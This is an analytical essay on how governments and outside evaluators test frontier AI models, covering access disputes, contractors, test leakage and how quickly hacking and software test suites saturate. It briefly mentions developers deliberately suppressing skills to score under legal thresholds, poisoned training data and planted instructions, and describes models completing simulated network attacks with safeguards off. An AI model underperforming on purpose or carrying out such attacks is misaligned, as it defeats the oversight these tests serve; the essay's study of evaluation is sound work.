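On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Press accounts indicated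 that the request covered the models launched that week. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". The security reason makes sense for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, because the government has an interest in fixing those flaws before more people can use the model.

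But the reason does not fit all the facts. AISI tested Astra in early September, so either American agencies had already finished with that model or the policy was less uniform than the official suggested. The reason is also hard to reconcile with the models launched on 22 September, because AISI could presumably buy access to them like any other customer once they were on sale. The request would therefore mainly have denied it time before the launch and versions with fewer safeguards.

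On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. Neither the White House nor the companies had yet commented when Reuters covered the report (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the reversal followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

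Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI regained access after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But 40 days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the news of the reversal. It is unclear how much of that delay the White House caused. Butcher writes that an American order prompted Anthropic to restrict the model, but at the launch Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

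In a speech the day after the Telegraph's report, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and gave AISI a significant role in shaping international technical standards. The legislation that Butcher describes would make operators of critical infrastructure report more AI-related security breaches, but it would not entitle AISI to see a model.

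A British access law might not have helped in September. Britain could forbid a company to sell a model there until AISI had tested it, but the US government could forbid the company to send the model abroad, as its export controls on Anthropic did in June. A company subject to both laws would probably keep the model out of Britain. That would protect British customers from some misuse of the model, but not from a foreign attacker who had access to it.

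### Why CAISI stopped publishing

The US government already had access to the models but restricted what its own testers could tell the public. In June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order that gave the NSA its testing role, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (relayed in Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

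Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He wrote to the White House science adviser and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later asked companies to hold models back from AISI. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and AI developers, and noted that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

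Budd accepted much of the administration's security case. He agreed that adversaries might steal American technology, or disrupt it by planting hidden instructions in the text a model reads or harmful examples in its training data. Publication could add to these dangers, because a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could show a hostile government which model was worth stealing and which methods worked best. Developers could also learn enough about the test from the report to train their models for it.

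These reasons support keeping the tasks, the successful attack methods and any unrepaired flaws secret. They are weaker reasons to withhold an overall score or the number of attempts the evaluators made. AISI published such information about Mythos Preview without releasing its cyber ranges. Secrecy also achieves little for an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, since a foreign government can download it and run its own tests.

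The joint report on Kimi K3 came out in July despite the order, but CAISI did not resume regular publication. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November.

### Does a closer tie to the White House help?

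The same Associated Press report said that CAISI had begun reporting informally to the White House. CAISI was still officially a division of the Commerce Department. The report relied on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still at the centre.

Critics quoted in the article fear that the White House will politicise decisions about hacking and biological weapons, or will have findings changed or toned down to please the technology industry. The article gives no example of an altered finding, so their concern is about what the arrangement allows. It is still reasonable, because an informal line of authority leaves few records. If someone in the White House asked for a score to be rechecked, or for a report to be held until after a product launch, a developer's rivals might never find out.

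Others told the Associated Press that being nearer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI's recent history gives this some support, since it had little part in the export-control decisions on Anthropic's models and its budget is small for its workload. Testers who talk regularly to the people making such decisions are more likely to influence them.

The value of that influence depends on how test results take effect. Where officials decide case by case, a result matters only if somebody powerful takes notice of it, so better contacts could well justify some loss of independence. Under a legal trigger, the duty would apply whether or not CAISI had the president's attention, but CAISI would need the developer, its competitors and eventually a judge to believe that nobody had pressured the testers. The new reporting line may therefore improve CAISI's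 position today while making its results less suitable for a trigger.

The article compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because crash results help buyers choose a car and give hardly anyone a new way to cause harm, while a full report on a hacking test might help someone carry out an attack. That risk explains why some of the evidence has to stay secret, but not why the public should hear nothing.

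### A legal right to test in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, a power that AISI and CAISI lack. The Commission can use it when the information it has collected is not enough to judge whether a provider is complying, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through the model's interface or by other technical means, ask for source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

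The threat of a fine that large would make selective cooperation like that seen in September much more expensive. The Commission could also insist on keeping access to a model long enough to repeat a disputed test. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission's power is therefore much clearer for a model already on sale than for one about to be released, and a duty to delay a release would need a test result before the release.

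A regulator with a right of access to models also needs tests to run on them. Writing a set of 100 tasks could take a specialist about two years. If the regulator started only when a worrying model appeared, several newer models would have replaced that model before the tasks were ready. The regulator could save some time by using Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, which other national institutes already use. It would still need private tasks, and people who could tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a badly run test.

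Without such people, the Commission could use its powers to demand the developer's own results, or hire outsiders to check them. This would be useful because a company that may face an inspection has a reason to keep better records and test more carefully. But the developer would still have chosen the tasks and how much effort to put into elicitation, and the Commission would struggle to show that a score just under a threshold understated the model's capabilities.

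Narayan gave a historical example of the same problem in his October speech. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in British factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan was arguing for institutions with deep expertise. AISI is a good example of one, but it has no legal right of access to the models it would test.

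### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

The deepest publicly known access for any outside evaluator comes from a private arrangement. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the material and share their conclusions.

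*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but that the company can require it to remove certain sensitive information. The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic used that exception to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

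METR's readers can at least tell when evidence is missing. METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In its spring assessment of four companies, METR reported that redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text. CAISI has no comparable public arrangement, so outsiders cannot tell how many reports it has withheld or what findings they contain.

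Some critics think METR's position is too weak for access to matter much. A month before the announcement, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the organisation is too small and too close to the industry. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors would have to withdraw under similar conditions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

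The objection about authority is the most serious one for a legal trigger. A bank supervisor can return after a critical report without the bank's consent, but METR can return only while Anthropic agrees. The arrangement shows that a company can let outsiders see unreleased models and internal records without stopping its work, which weakens the claim that deep access is impractical. However, it doesn't show that the company would continue if a bad finding could delay a product. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, EconoTimes reported. A private review of company records may be excellent evidence about risk even if a second team could not repeat it.

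### What breaks when access is a favour

Discretion over publication does not change a test's score, and a classified test can be valid and finish on time. But independent scientists cannot repeat a test they know nothing about, and a developer cannot properly challenge a result without seeing the record. Mistakes would also be harder to find. Outsiders know that AISI and CAISI reached different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier only because both bodies published their work.

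Companies' discretion over access does more damage. A company that supplies a model late can make the result useless without refusing access. If it supplies only the public version, evaluators may be unable to tell whether the model lacks an ability or its safeguards are blocking it. If a result is disputed after the company has replaced the model, evaluators need continued access to the old version to repeat the test, and a voluntary agreement may not guarantee it.

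The rule would also treat competitors unequally. If Britain had required extra safeguards in September 2026 for any model that completed AISI's 32-step attack before release, OpenAI's Astra could have triggered the duty because AISI tested it. Mythos 5.1 would have been exempt however capable it was, because AISI did not receive it before launch. A company that did not submit a dangerous model for testing would have had a legal advantage over one that cooperated.

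Voluntary access has probably worked better so far than it would if test results triggered legal duties. Companies have shared models with AISI and CAISI while a bad result usually led to private advice and fixes, which help the company as well as the public. If a bad result could delay a product for months, the developer that most expected to fail would have the strongest reason not to participate.

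## How much of the work depends on contractors and outside experts?

A government can outsource four parts of a capability test: the tasks, the staff who run them, secure facilities, and the judgement of what the results mean. But if a legal duty depends on the result, the government has to make that judgement itself. Someone must decide how hard to try to draw out the model's capabilities, whether a failed run counts, and whether the score crosses the threshold. A company that contests the answer needs an official who is accountable for it.

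The other parts are easier to contract out, with conditions. Contractors can write the tasks if the government chooses which ability to measure, controls the finished set of tasks and has staff good enough to reject bad work. They can run most of the attempts if government staff can repeat the ones that determine the result. Renting a laboratory or data centre is a small risk as long as the government controls the logs. Outside experts can grade individual answers if they follow a rubric the government has approved and do not know which model wrote each answer.

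### What AISI and CAISI have bought

AISI has bought in hacking expertise almost from the start. In early 2024, when it was about three months old, it hired Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. According to Find a Tender, a British government procurement site, AISI awarded the contract without competition on the grounds that only Pattern Labs could supply the services. The contract's value later rose to a final £293,151 (Contracts Finder, 2024).

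AISI went back to the company that September. A notice from DSIT (2024) covers the design of hacking tests, including the questions and a justification that the set was comprehensive. A second notice from DSIT (2024) covers research on safeguards by a team that met an AISI researcher once a week.

AISI then paid Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, for capture-the-flag tasks (DSIT, 2025) and later hired it as a broader testing partner. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) describes the larger contract, for which AISI received 18 bids.

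| Buyer and supplier | Work | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Pattern Labs | Hacking tests, safeguards and advice | February–April 2024 | £293,151 |
| AISI, Pattern Labs | Design of hacking tests | September 2024–June 2025 | £459,000 |
| AISI, Pattern Labs | Safeguards research | September 2024–June 2025 | £459,875 |
| AISI, Rethink Priorities | Capture-the-flag tasks | December 2024–September 2025 | £545,000 |
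| AISI, Rethink Priorities UK | Research and tests on hacking and autonomy | From July 2025 | £5 million |
| CAISI, five suppliers | Chemistry and biology tests | August 2025, for up to five years | Up to $3 million |

The five British contracts total about £6.8 million over several years, roughly a tenth of AISI's funding for a single year. AISI therefore does most of its work with its own staff, but outsiders have helped decide what its hacking tests contain.

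Contractors have a similar role in chemistry and biology. Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*, a listing on a procurement-tracking site, describes a supplier that would write questions and grading rubrics, provide expert scores for comparison, and have experts grade the models' answers. AISI would give detailed guidance on each piece of work, which it can do only because it employs people who understand the subject.

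NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) lists CAISI's five suppliers in this field: Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. Their agreements set the terms in advance, and CAISI orders work as needed. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* shows one order to SecureBio, worth $331,800.

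### DualChem

CAISI has a different kind of arrangement with Scale AI, which builds testing systems for companies and governments. In February 2025, the two signed a Collaborative Research and Development Agreement, which lets a federal body and a private partner do research together. The agreement's first product, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on laboratory chemistry, from designing molecules to making and purifying them. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Each question could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm. Scale tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50% correct, and the best scored about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks without a model and 48% with one. Models often identified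 a possible harmful use for a question and answered it anyway.

The test is large enough to give a fairly precise score. If the 600 questions were independent, the standard error near 50% would be about two percentage points, and a model with a true rate of 45% would reach a 50% threshold by chance less than 1% of the time.

Interpreting the score is a harder problem for a legal duty. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Sehwag, who led the research, gave the example of a question about synthesising a protein, where the same process could make a good material or a bad one. A model that answers such questions well is good at chemistry, so a duty based on the raw score could apply to every strong science model. The 16-point gain among people with chemistry degrees is better evidence of what a model adds, but a legislator would still need to know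 how closely success on these questions correlates with success at making a weapon.

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the questions are "held out", meaning that developers cannot train on them. Government experts informed the choice of topics, but Scale developed the test and ran the models, so it has the questions. Neither Sehwag nor Fenkell said whether CAISI has exclusive use of them, or whether Scale may use them in paid work for developers. Those terms matter because Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A version used to trigger legal duties would need new questions that only the government controlled.

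Fenkell agreed that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said Scale could easily build similar tests in any field the government cared about.

### Questions a company cannot write

Some tests need knowledge that a commercial supplier may not lawfully hold. A question detailed enough to test whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon may be classified, and so may the correct answer.

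CAISI gets this help through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the US government that it set up in November 2024 and chairs. The Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories take part, including Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design nuclear weapons. The founding members also included the Defense Department, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, according to NIST. The group covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security as well as hacking. Its members regularly give CAISI feedback on its tests.

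Experts at the national laboratories have clearances, secure buildings and no need to win the next contract. But they answer to their own departments, and CAISI has no evident power to make a laboratory put a model test ahead of its other work. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* also describes a formal push by the Trump administration for the laboratories to collaborate with the leading AI companies, so a laboratory could end up judging a model from a company it depends on for research.

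Software may reduce the need for shared secure facilities. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, on testing models when the model, the data or the tasks must stay confidential (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). OpenMined's program PySyft lets an outsider send code to a computer that holds private data. The data's owner can check the code, run it and return only the result. In principle, CAISI could use such methods to score a model without showing the developer the tasks or seeing the model's parameters.

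The agreement is for research, and NIST expects it to inform voluntary standards. This approach works best for tests that use a fixed list of questions. But in a hacking test, the evaluator has to watch hundreds of steps and adjust the tools, and anyone who could read the logs of those steps would learn much of the task.

### Europe buys in more of the work

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, has turned to contractors for much of the technical work. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the value of its tender at €9.08 million, in six parts. Five cover types of risk:

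- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- hacking
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society

The sixth pays for software and cloud support for testing AI agents.

Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, contractors working on the five risks build new tests that are private to the Commission, write a standard procedure for assessing risk, and carry out complex tests on request. They also organise workshops with the AI Office that produce risk scenarios and "corresponding thresholds", so they help propose the thresholds as well as build the tests. This is acceptable if officials make the final choice and can explain it, which requires them to know enough to find flaws in the proposal themselves.

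A group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the part on chemical, biological and nuclear risks and has three years to do the work (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). The group includes SecureBio, which mentions its earlier contract with CAISI in its announcement of the award (SecureBio, 2026). It also includes SaferAI, which was the only bidder when AISI hired it in October 2025 to review AISI's risk assessment methods (Find a Tender).

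American and European governments are thus drawing on the same few specialists, which spreads good methods quickly. But if SecureBio misjudged which laboratory skills matter most, its mistake could enter both sets of tests, and agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

### Faster, if nobody else can bid

The best reason to use contractors is to get rare expertise. NIST has advertised for staff to test biological AI models under a special hiring power for occupations that its notice says have a "severe shortage of candidates". A team of a few dozen people cannot employ a specialist, such as a virologist, chemist or weapons expert, for every kind of task, and would not need all of them every week. Agreements like CAISI's let the team pay specialists only when it has work for them.

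Speed is a weaker argument for using contractors. AISI's first contract with Pattern Labs began 17 days after the closing date in the official notice, but AISI awarded it without competition. CAISI used open competition for its chemistry and biology agreements, and the process took longer. NIST published the request on 2 April 2025, chose the suppliers on 14 August, and placed the SecureBio order on 17 October, more than six months after the request. DualChem appeared 20 months after Scale and CAISI signed their agreement, long enough for about five generations of models by Lord Tarassenko's measure.

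Contractors can add capacity quickly once an agreement is in place. A government that starts looking for a contractor when a worrying model appears will probably have to choose between a slow competitive bidding process and a direct award to a company it already knows.

### Suppliers with two kinds of customer

Irregular is the clearest case of a supplier that works for both the government and the companies whose models it tests. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* says that OpenAI's system cards cite the company's tests and that it wrote a paper with Anthropic on protecting models while they run. The British government and Anthropic both use its SOLVE scoring framework (SiliconANGLE, 2025). When Irregular announced an $80 million fundraising, it claimed millions of dollars in annual revenue (SecurityWeek, *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*). AISI's three contracts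 were worth £1.2 million over about a year and a half, so private customers may well matter more to the business.

Signature Science, one of CAISI's five suppliers, also offers its services to AI developers. The services include attempts by its experts to misuse a model and laboratory studies of whether a model helps novices, according to Signature Science (2025).

Nothing in the published results suggests that either company has skewed a test. Developers pay such firms to find weaknesses, so a firm known for leniency could lose work. The risk is greater when a score can trigger legal duties, because a developer would then gain from scoring just under the threshold. A supplier could distort the results without cheating, by selling a developer practice tests built on the same ideas as the government's. The developer's next model could then do unusually well or, if the developer wanted a low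 score, its engineers would know which skills to suppress.

A ban on suppliers with industry customers would remove most of the conflict of interest, but it would also exclude many of the best suppliers, because they get practice on unreleased models by working for developers. The European Commission applies a similar rule to individuals. Members of its scientific panel, which advises on general-purpose models, may not work for or have a contract with any AI provider during their term. The rules for firms were less settled in June 2026, when the Commission was still recruiting participants for a workshop on the qualifications that outside evaluators should have. It planned to send invitations by 7 July, less than four weeks before its testing powers began.

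AI developers can also fund an evaluator directly. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The project is separate from testing, but if a rival triggered a legal duty and OpenAI did not, the rival would surely cite the pledge as a sign of bias.

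### Do the remedies work?

Competition appears to have reduced AISI's dependence on one company for hacking tests. In early 2024, AISI said that only Pattern Labs could do the work. By July 2025, it had received 18 bids for a much larger contract. AISI clearly had more choice, although the two contracts differed in scope and a bid doesn't prove that the bidder would do the work well.

Training permanent staff has a less encouraging record. In October 2025 AISI's parent department gave Avella Security a three-month contract, worth £98,736, to pass on its knowledge of computer security to a permanent member of staff (DSIT (2025)). In June 2026 the department hired Avella again on a short contract, this time for security and programme support at AISI, because the work needed "immediate continuity" (DSIT (2026)). The two contracts may have covered different work, but the department still relied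 on Avella after paying it to train an employee.

Using several suppliers limits the damage from a leak. If three firms each write a third of the tasks, one careless firm exposes only that third. Evaluators could also look for a leak by checking whether a model does suspiciously well on one firm's tasks. For a model scoring around 50%, the standard error of the difference between one third of a 100-task suite and the rest is:

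√(0.25/33 + 0.25/67) ≈ 0.106, or 10.6 percentage points

A gap would have to be about 21 points to stand out clearly from chance, or 8.5 points with 600 tasks. But with three suppliers, three sets of people could leak something, and government staff would have three sets of work to check.

A second team using its own tasks provides a stronger check. In their March 2026 study of token budgets, AISI and Irregular found the same broad pattern using separate questions. But one limited tokens and the other limited turns, so their scores were not directly comparable. A test that triggers legal duties would first have to set these limits.

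### What Inspect saves

AISI's free testing software, Inspect, makes it easier to change suppliers. A test in Inspect has three separate parts: a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls the prompts and tools the model gets, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Staff can run one contractor's tasks on any company's model, or improve the tools without changing the marking. Inspect can also run the model's commands on an isolated system, and it logs each step. If a contractor delivers its tasks in this format, the government can keep using them after the contract ends, and a second team can repeat the test without rebuilding the setup.

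In June 2026 the AI Security Institute released more of its testing software as part of an "Engineering Playbook". Small institutes gain the most, since their few engineers would otherwise have to build the same tools. But free software does not eliminate all engineering costs. The Commission's tender still has a separate part for an agent-testing interface and cloud support.

Inspect also does not help evaluators choose tasks. It runs a badly designed biology question as smoothly as a good one, and a carelessly written prompt produces a low score that looks official. A fault in a shared scorer could affect several governments' results at once. Each government must still write its own private tasks or trust an ally to share them.

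## How quickly do the tests go out of date?

Private tasks lose value over time even if nobody leaks them. The faster this happens, the more people an evaluator needs to write new ones, and the less likely it is that a test named in a law will still work a few years later.

### Four ways a test ages

Tests go out of date most visibly through saturation. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that to measure a model's ability, an evaluator needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it fails. When a model solves nearly every task, the evaluator knows that the model is at least as good as the hardest task requires, but not how much better.

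Leakage is the contamination problem described earlier, in which a model trains on the test. Evaluators can cause it themselves through the prompts they send, so METR runs its private tasks on an open-weight model only if the company hosting the model keeps no data. Publishing results carries a similar risk because a detailed account of how one model broke into a network could help train the next.

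Elicitation methods also go out of date. AISI kept its main hacking suite on simple agent software and a low token limit so that it could compare models over several years, and it accepts that this holds back the newest models most. METR chooses the software for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. That brings the score closer to the model's best, but a rise in scores from one model to the next may then come partly from the software. Outdated elicitation lowers scores and leakage raises them, so a test with both problems could produce figures that look reasonable.

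Finally, tests go out of date because the real threat changes. AISI's Mahmoud Ghanem said in February 2025 that AI agents were rarely, if ever, seen attacking real networks (Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). That autumn Anthropic reported a large spying campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely, and by August 2026 suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which describes these cases, argues that testing a model alone understates the risk because attackers combine it with other tools. Booz Allen is a consultancy with an interest in selling cyber defence, but AISI's results with different agent software and token limits suggest the same.

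### From public puzzles to Zero Energy

AISI's hacking tests have had to change for all four reasons. When AISI started in 2023, many evaluators simply graded a model's answers to questions. AISI moved early to automated hacking challenges because it often had only a short time with a model before release. It first commissioned its own capture-the-flag tasks, then adapted public ones. Hundreds of people had already attempted the public tasks, so AISI could compare models with humans at no cost. But players like to publish their solutions, and a model may have been trained on them.

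By early 2025 Ghanem saw deeper problems with this kind of task. Most of the puzzles ran only on Linux servers, while company networks also use Windows. The machines in a puzzle could usually all reach one another, so an agent hardly had to explore, and it met few false leads. To succeed, it only had to find a hidden piece of text, not get stolen data out of the network or avoid defenders. Ghanem said a model's ability to avoid being caught was probably the first thing he would want to check.

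AISI therefore began building cyber ranges from scratch. Existing ranges were a poor fit. Some suited the AI systems of the early 2020s, and others taught human students one weakness at a time. A realistic range needs firewalls, several operating systems, and clues spread across the network, such as a document on one machine that describes the layout of another part. Software that assembles ranges automatically does this badly. Ghanem suspected that good ranges were scarce because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks.

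In March 2026 AISI published results for seven models on its first two ranges. Models completed both within about two months.

| Range | What it simulates | First reported completion | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Cooling Tower | 7-step attack on industrial control equipment | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview |
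| Zero Energy | Attack on a hardened company network with no planted route in | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |

(The number of steps in Cooling Tower comes from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.)

Zero Energy is the hardest of a series of ranges that AISI built after April in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows systems, for the main company, its management and its researchers, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches for attacks on individual machines. The model started with a connection to the network but no passwords. It had to recover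 the scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research systems, without any hints from AISI about how to do so.

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts had spent five months on the range and that AISI expected it to last for some time, but the two Astra models solved it when AISI first tested them.

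The success rates don't separate the two Astra models, because 12 successes out of 12 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true success rate above about 74%, and 11 out of 11 with any rate above about 72%. Time and cost still separate them. GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An evaluator could keep using the range to compare models for a while by measuring the cost of each success.

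The result has several limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human or AI security team to respond to the attack. Almost two years after Ghanem's talk, AISI still could not use its hardest published range to answer the question he wanted to check first. AISI also switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it worked badly on virtual machines nested inside other virtual machines. Nested virtual machines had been central to AISI's plans in 2025, because they gave its engineers close control over the network.

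A mistake in the range's router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Correcting it would improve the test, but AISI could not then assume that old and new scores were comparable. The software also lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards, and the network had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. An evaluator would have to keep updating a range like this just to keep it similar to real networks.

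### A 12-hour limit at AISI

AISI estimates trends from a different set of hacking tasks, which it calls its narrow suite. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for example by working out how a program operates or by attacking a website. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from May 2026.

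AISI measures time horizons on this suite at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a time horizon of 16 minutes under the suite's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI then fits a curve to the results of the best models at each date to find how quickly the horizon doubles.

AISI's estimate of the doubling time has kept falling. It was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, the latter for the period since late 2024. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when any single model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and by July the estimate had fallen to about two to three months with the same token limit.

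Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also too capable for the suite, which had no tasks long enough to make them fail regularly. AISI could therefore put a lower limit on their time horizons but not a useful upper one. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

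Without the token limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate time horizons. The limit kept the test suite usable for longer by making the models perform worse.

In May AISI said it was building new ranges, improving the old ones and adding active defences. Zero Energy shows that AISI can produce a much harder test within months, but also that harder tests don't necessarily last longer.

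### METR ran out of long tasks too

METR has had the same trouble with software tasks. It pays professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long each one takes. It then runs a model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs, and calculates the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which it has a 50% success rate. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

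METR released an enlarged suite in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). If a duty applied to models with a horizon of at least eight hours, METR could not have said with confidence whether Opus 4.6 was covered.

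Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. A company near a threshold could reasonably contest a score that changed that much without any new test runs. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, it warned that all measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the test suite it was using.

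In METR's latest statement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research "are getting harder to measure". METR has added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of the new tasks asked models to design tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, so evaluators cannot yet rely on models to replace old tests.

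### Calculating a suite's useful life

A simple formula shows how building time and the pace of progress interact. Let h be the best model's time horizon when work on a suite begins, H the length of the suite's longest task, and D the time in which the horizon doubles. After t months the horizon will be:

horizon after t months = h × 2^(t/D)

The suite stops being useful for measuring the leading models when their horizon reaches H. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the useful life T:

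T = D × log₂(H/h)

Suppose the longest task takes an expert 16 hours, the best model can manage two-hour tasks, and the horizon doubles every four months. The horizon has to double three times to reach 16 hours, so T is 12 months. If the suite takes nine months to build, the evaluators can use it for three months. With a doubling time of eight months, T is 24 months and they can use it for 15 months.

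| Doubling time | Useful life from the start of building | Months of use after nine months of building |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | 15 |
| 4.7 months | 14 months | 5 |
| 4 months | 12 months | 3 |
| 2.5 months | 7.5 months | None |

The first two rows use AISI's estimates from November 2025 and February 2026, and the last uses a value within AISI's July range. A team that planned a test suite around the November estimate would have expected to use it for more than a year. At the July pace, models would have outgrown the suite six weeks before the team finished it.

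Longer tasks help less than one might expect, because doubling the length of the longest task adds only one doubling time to the suite's life. The same formula gives the length needed for two years of use after nine months of building:

H = h × 2^(33/D)

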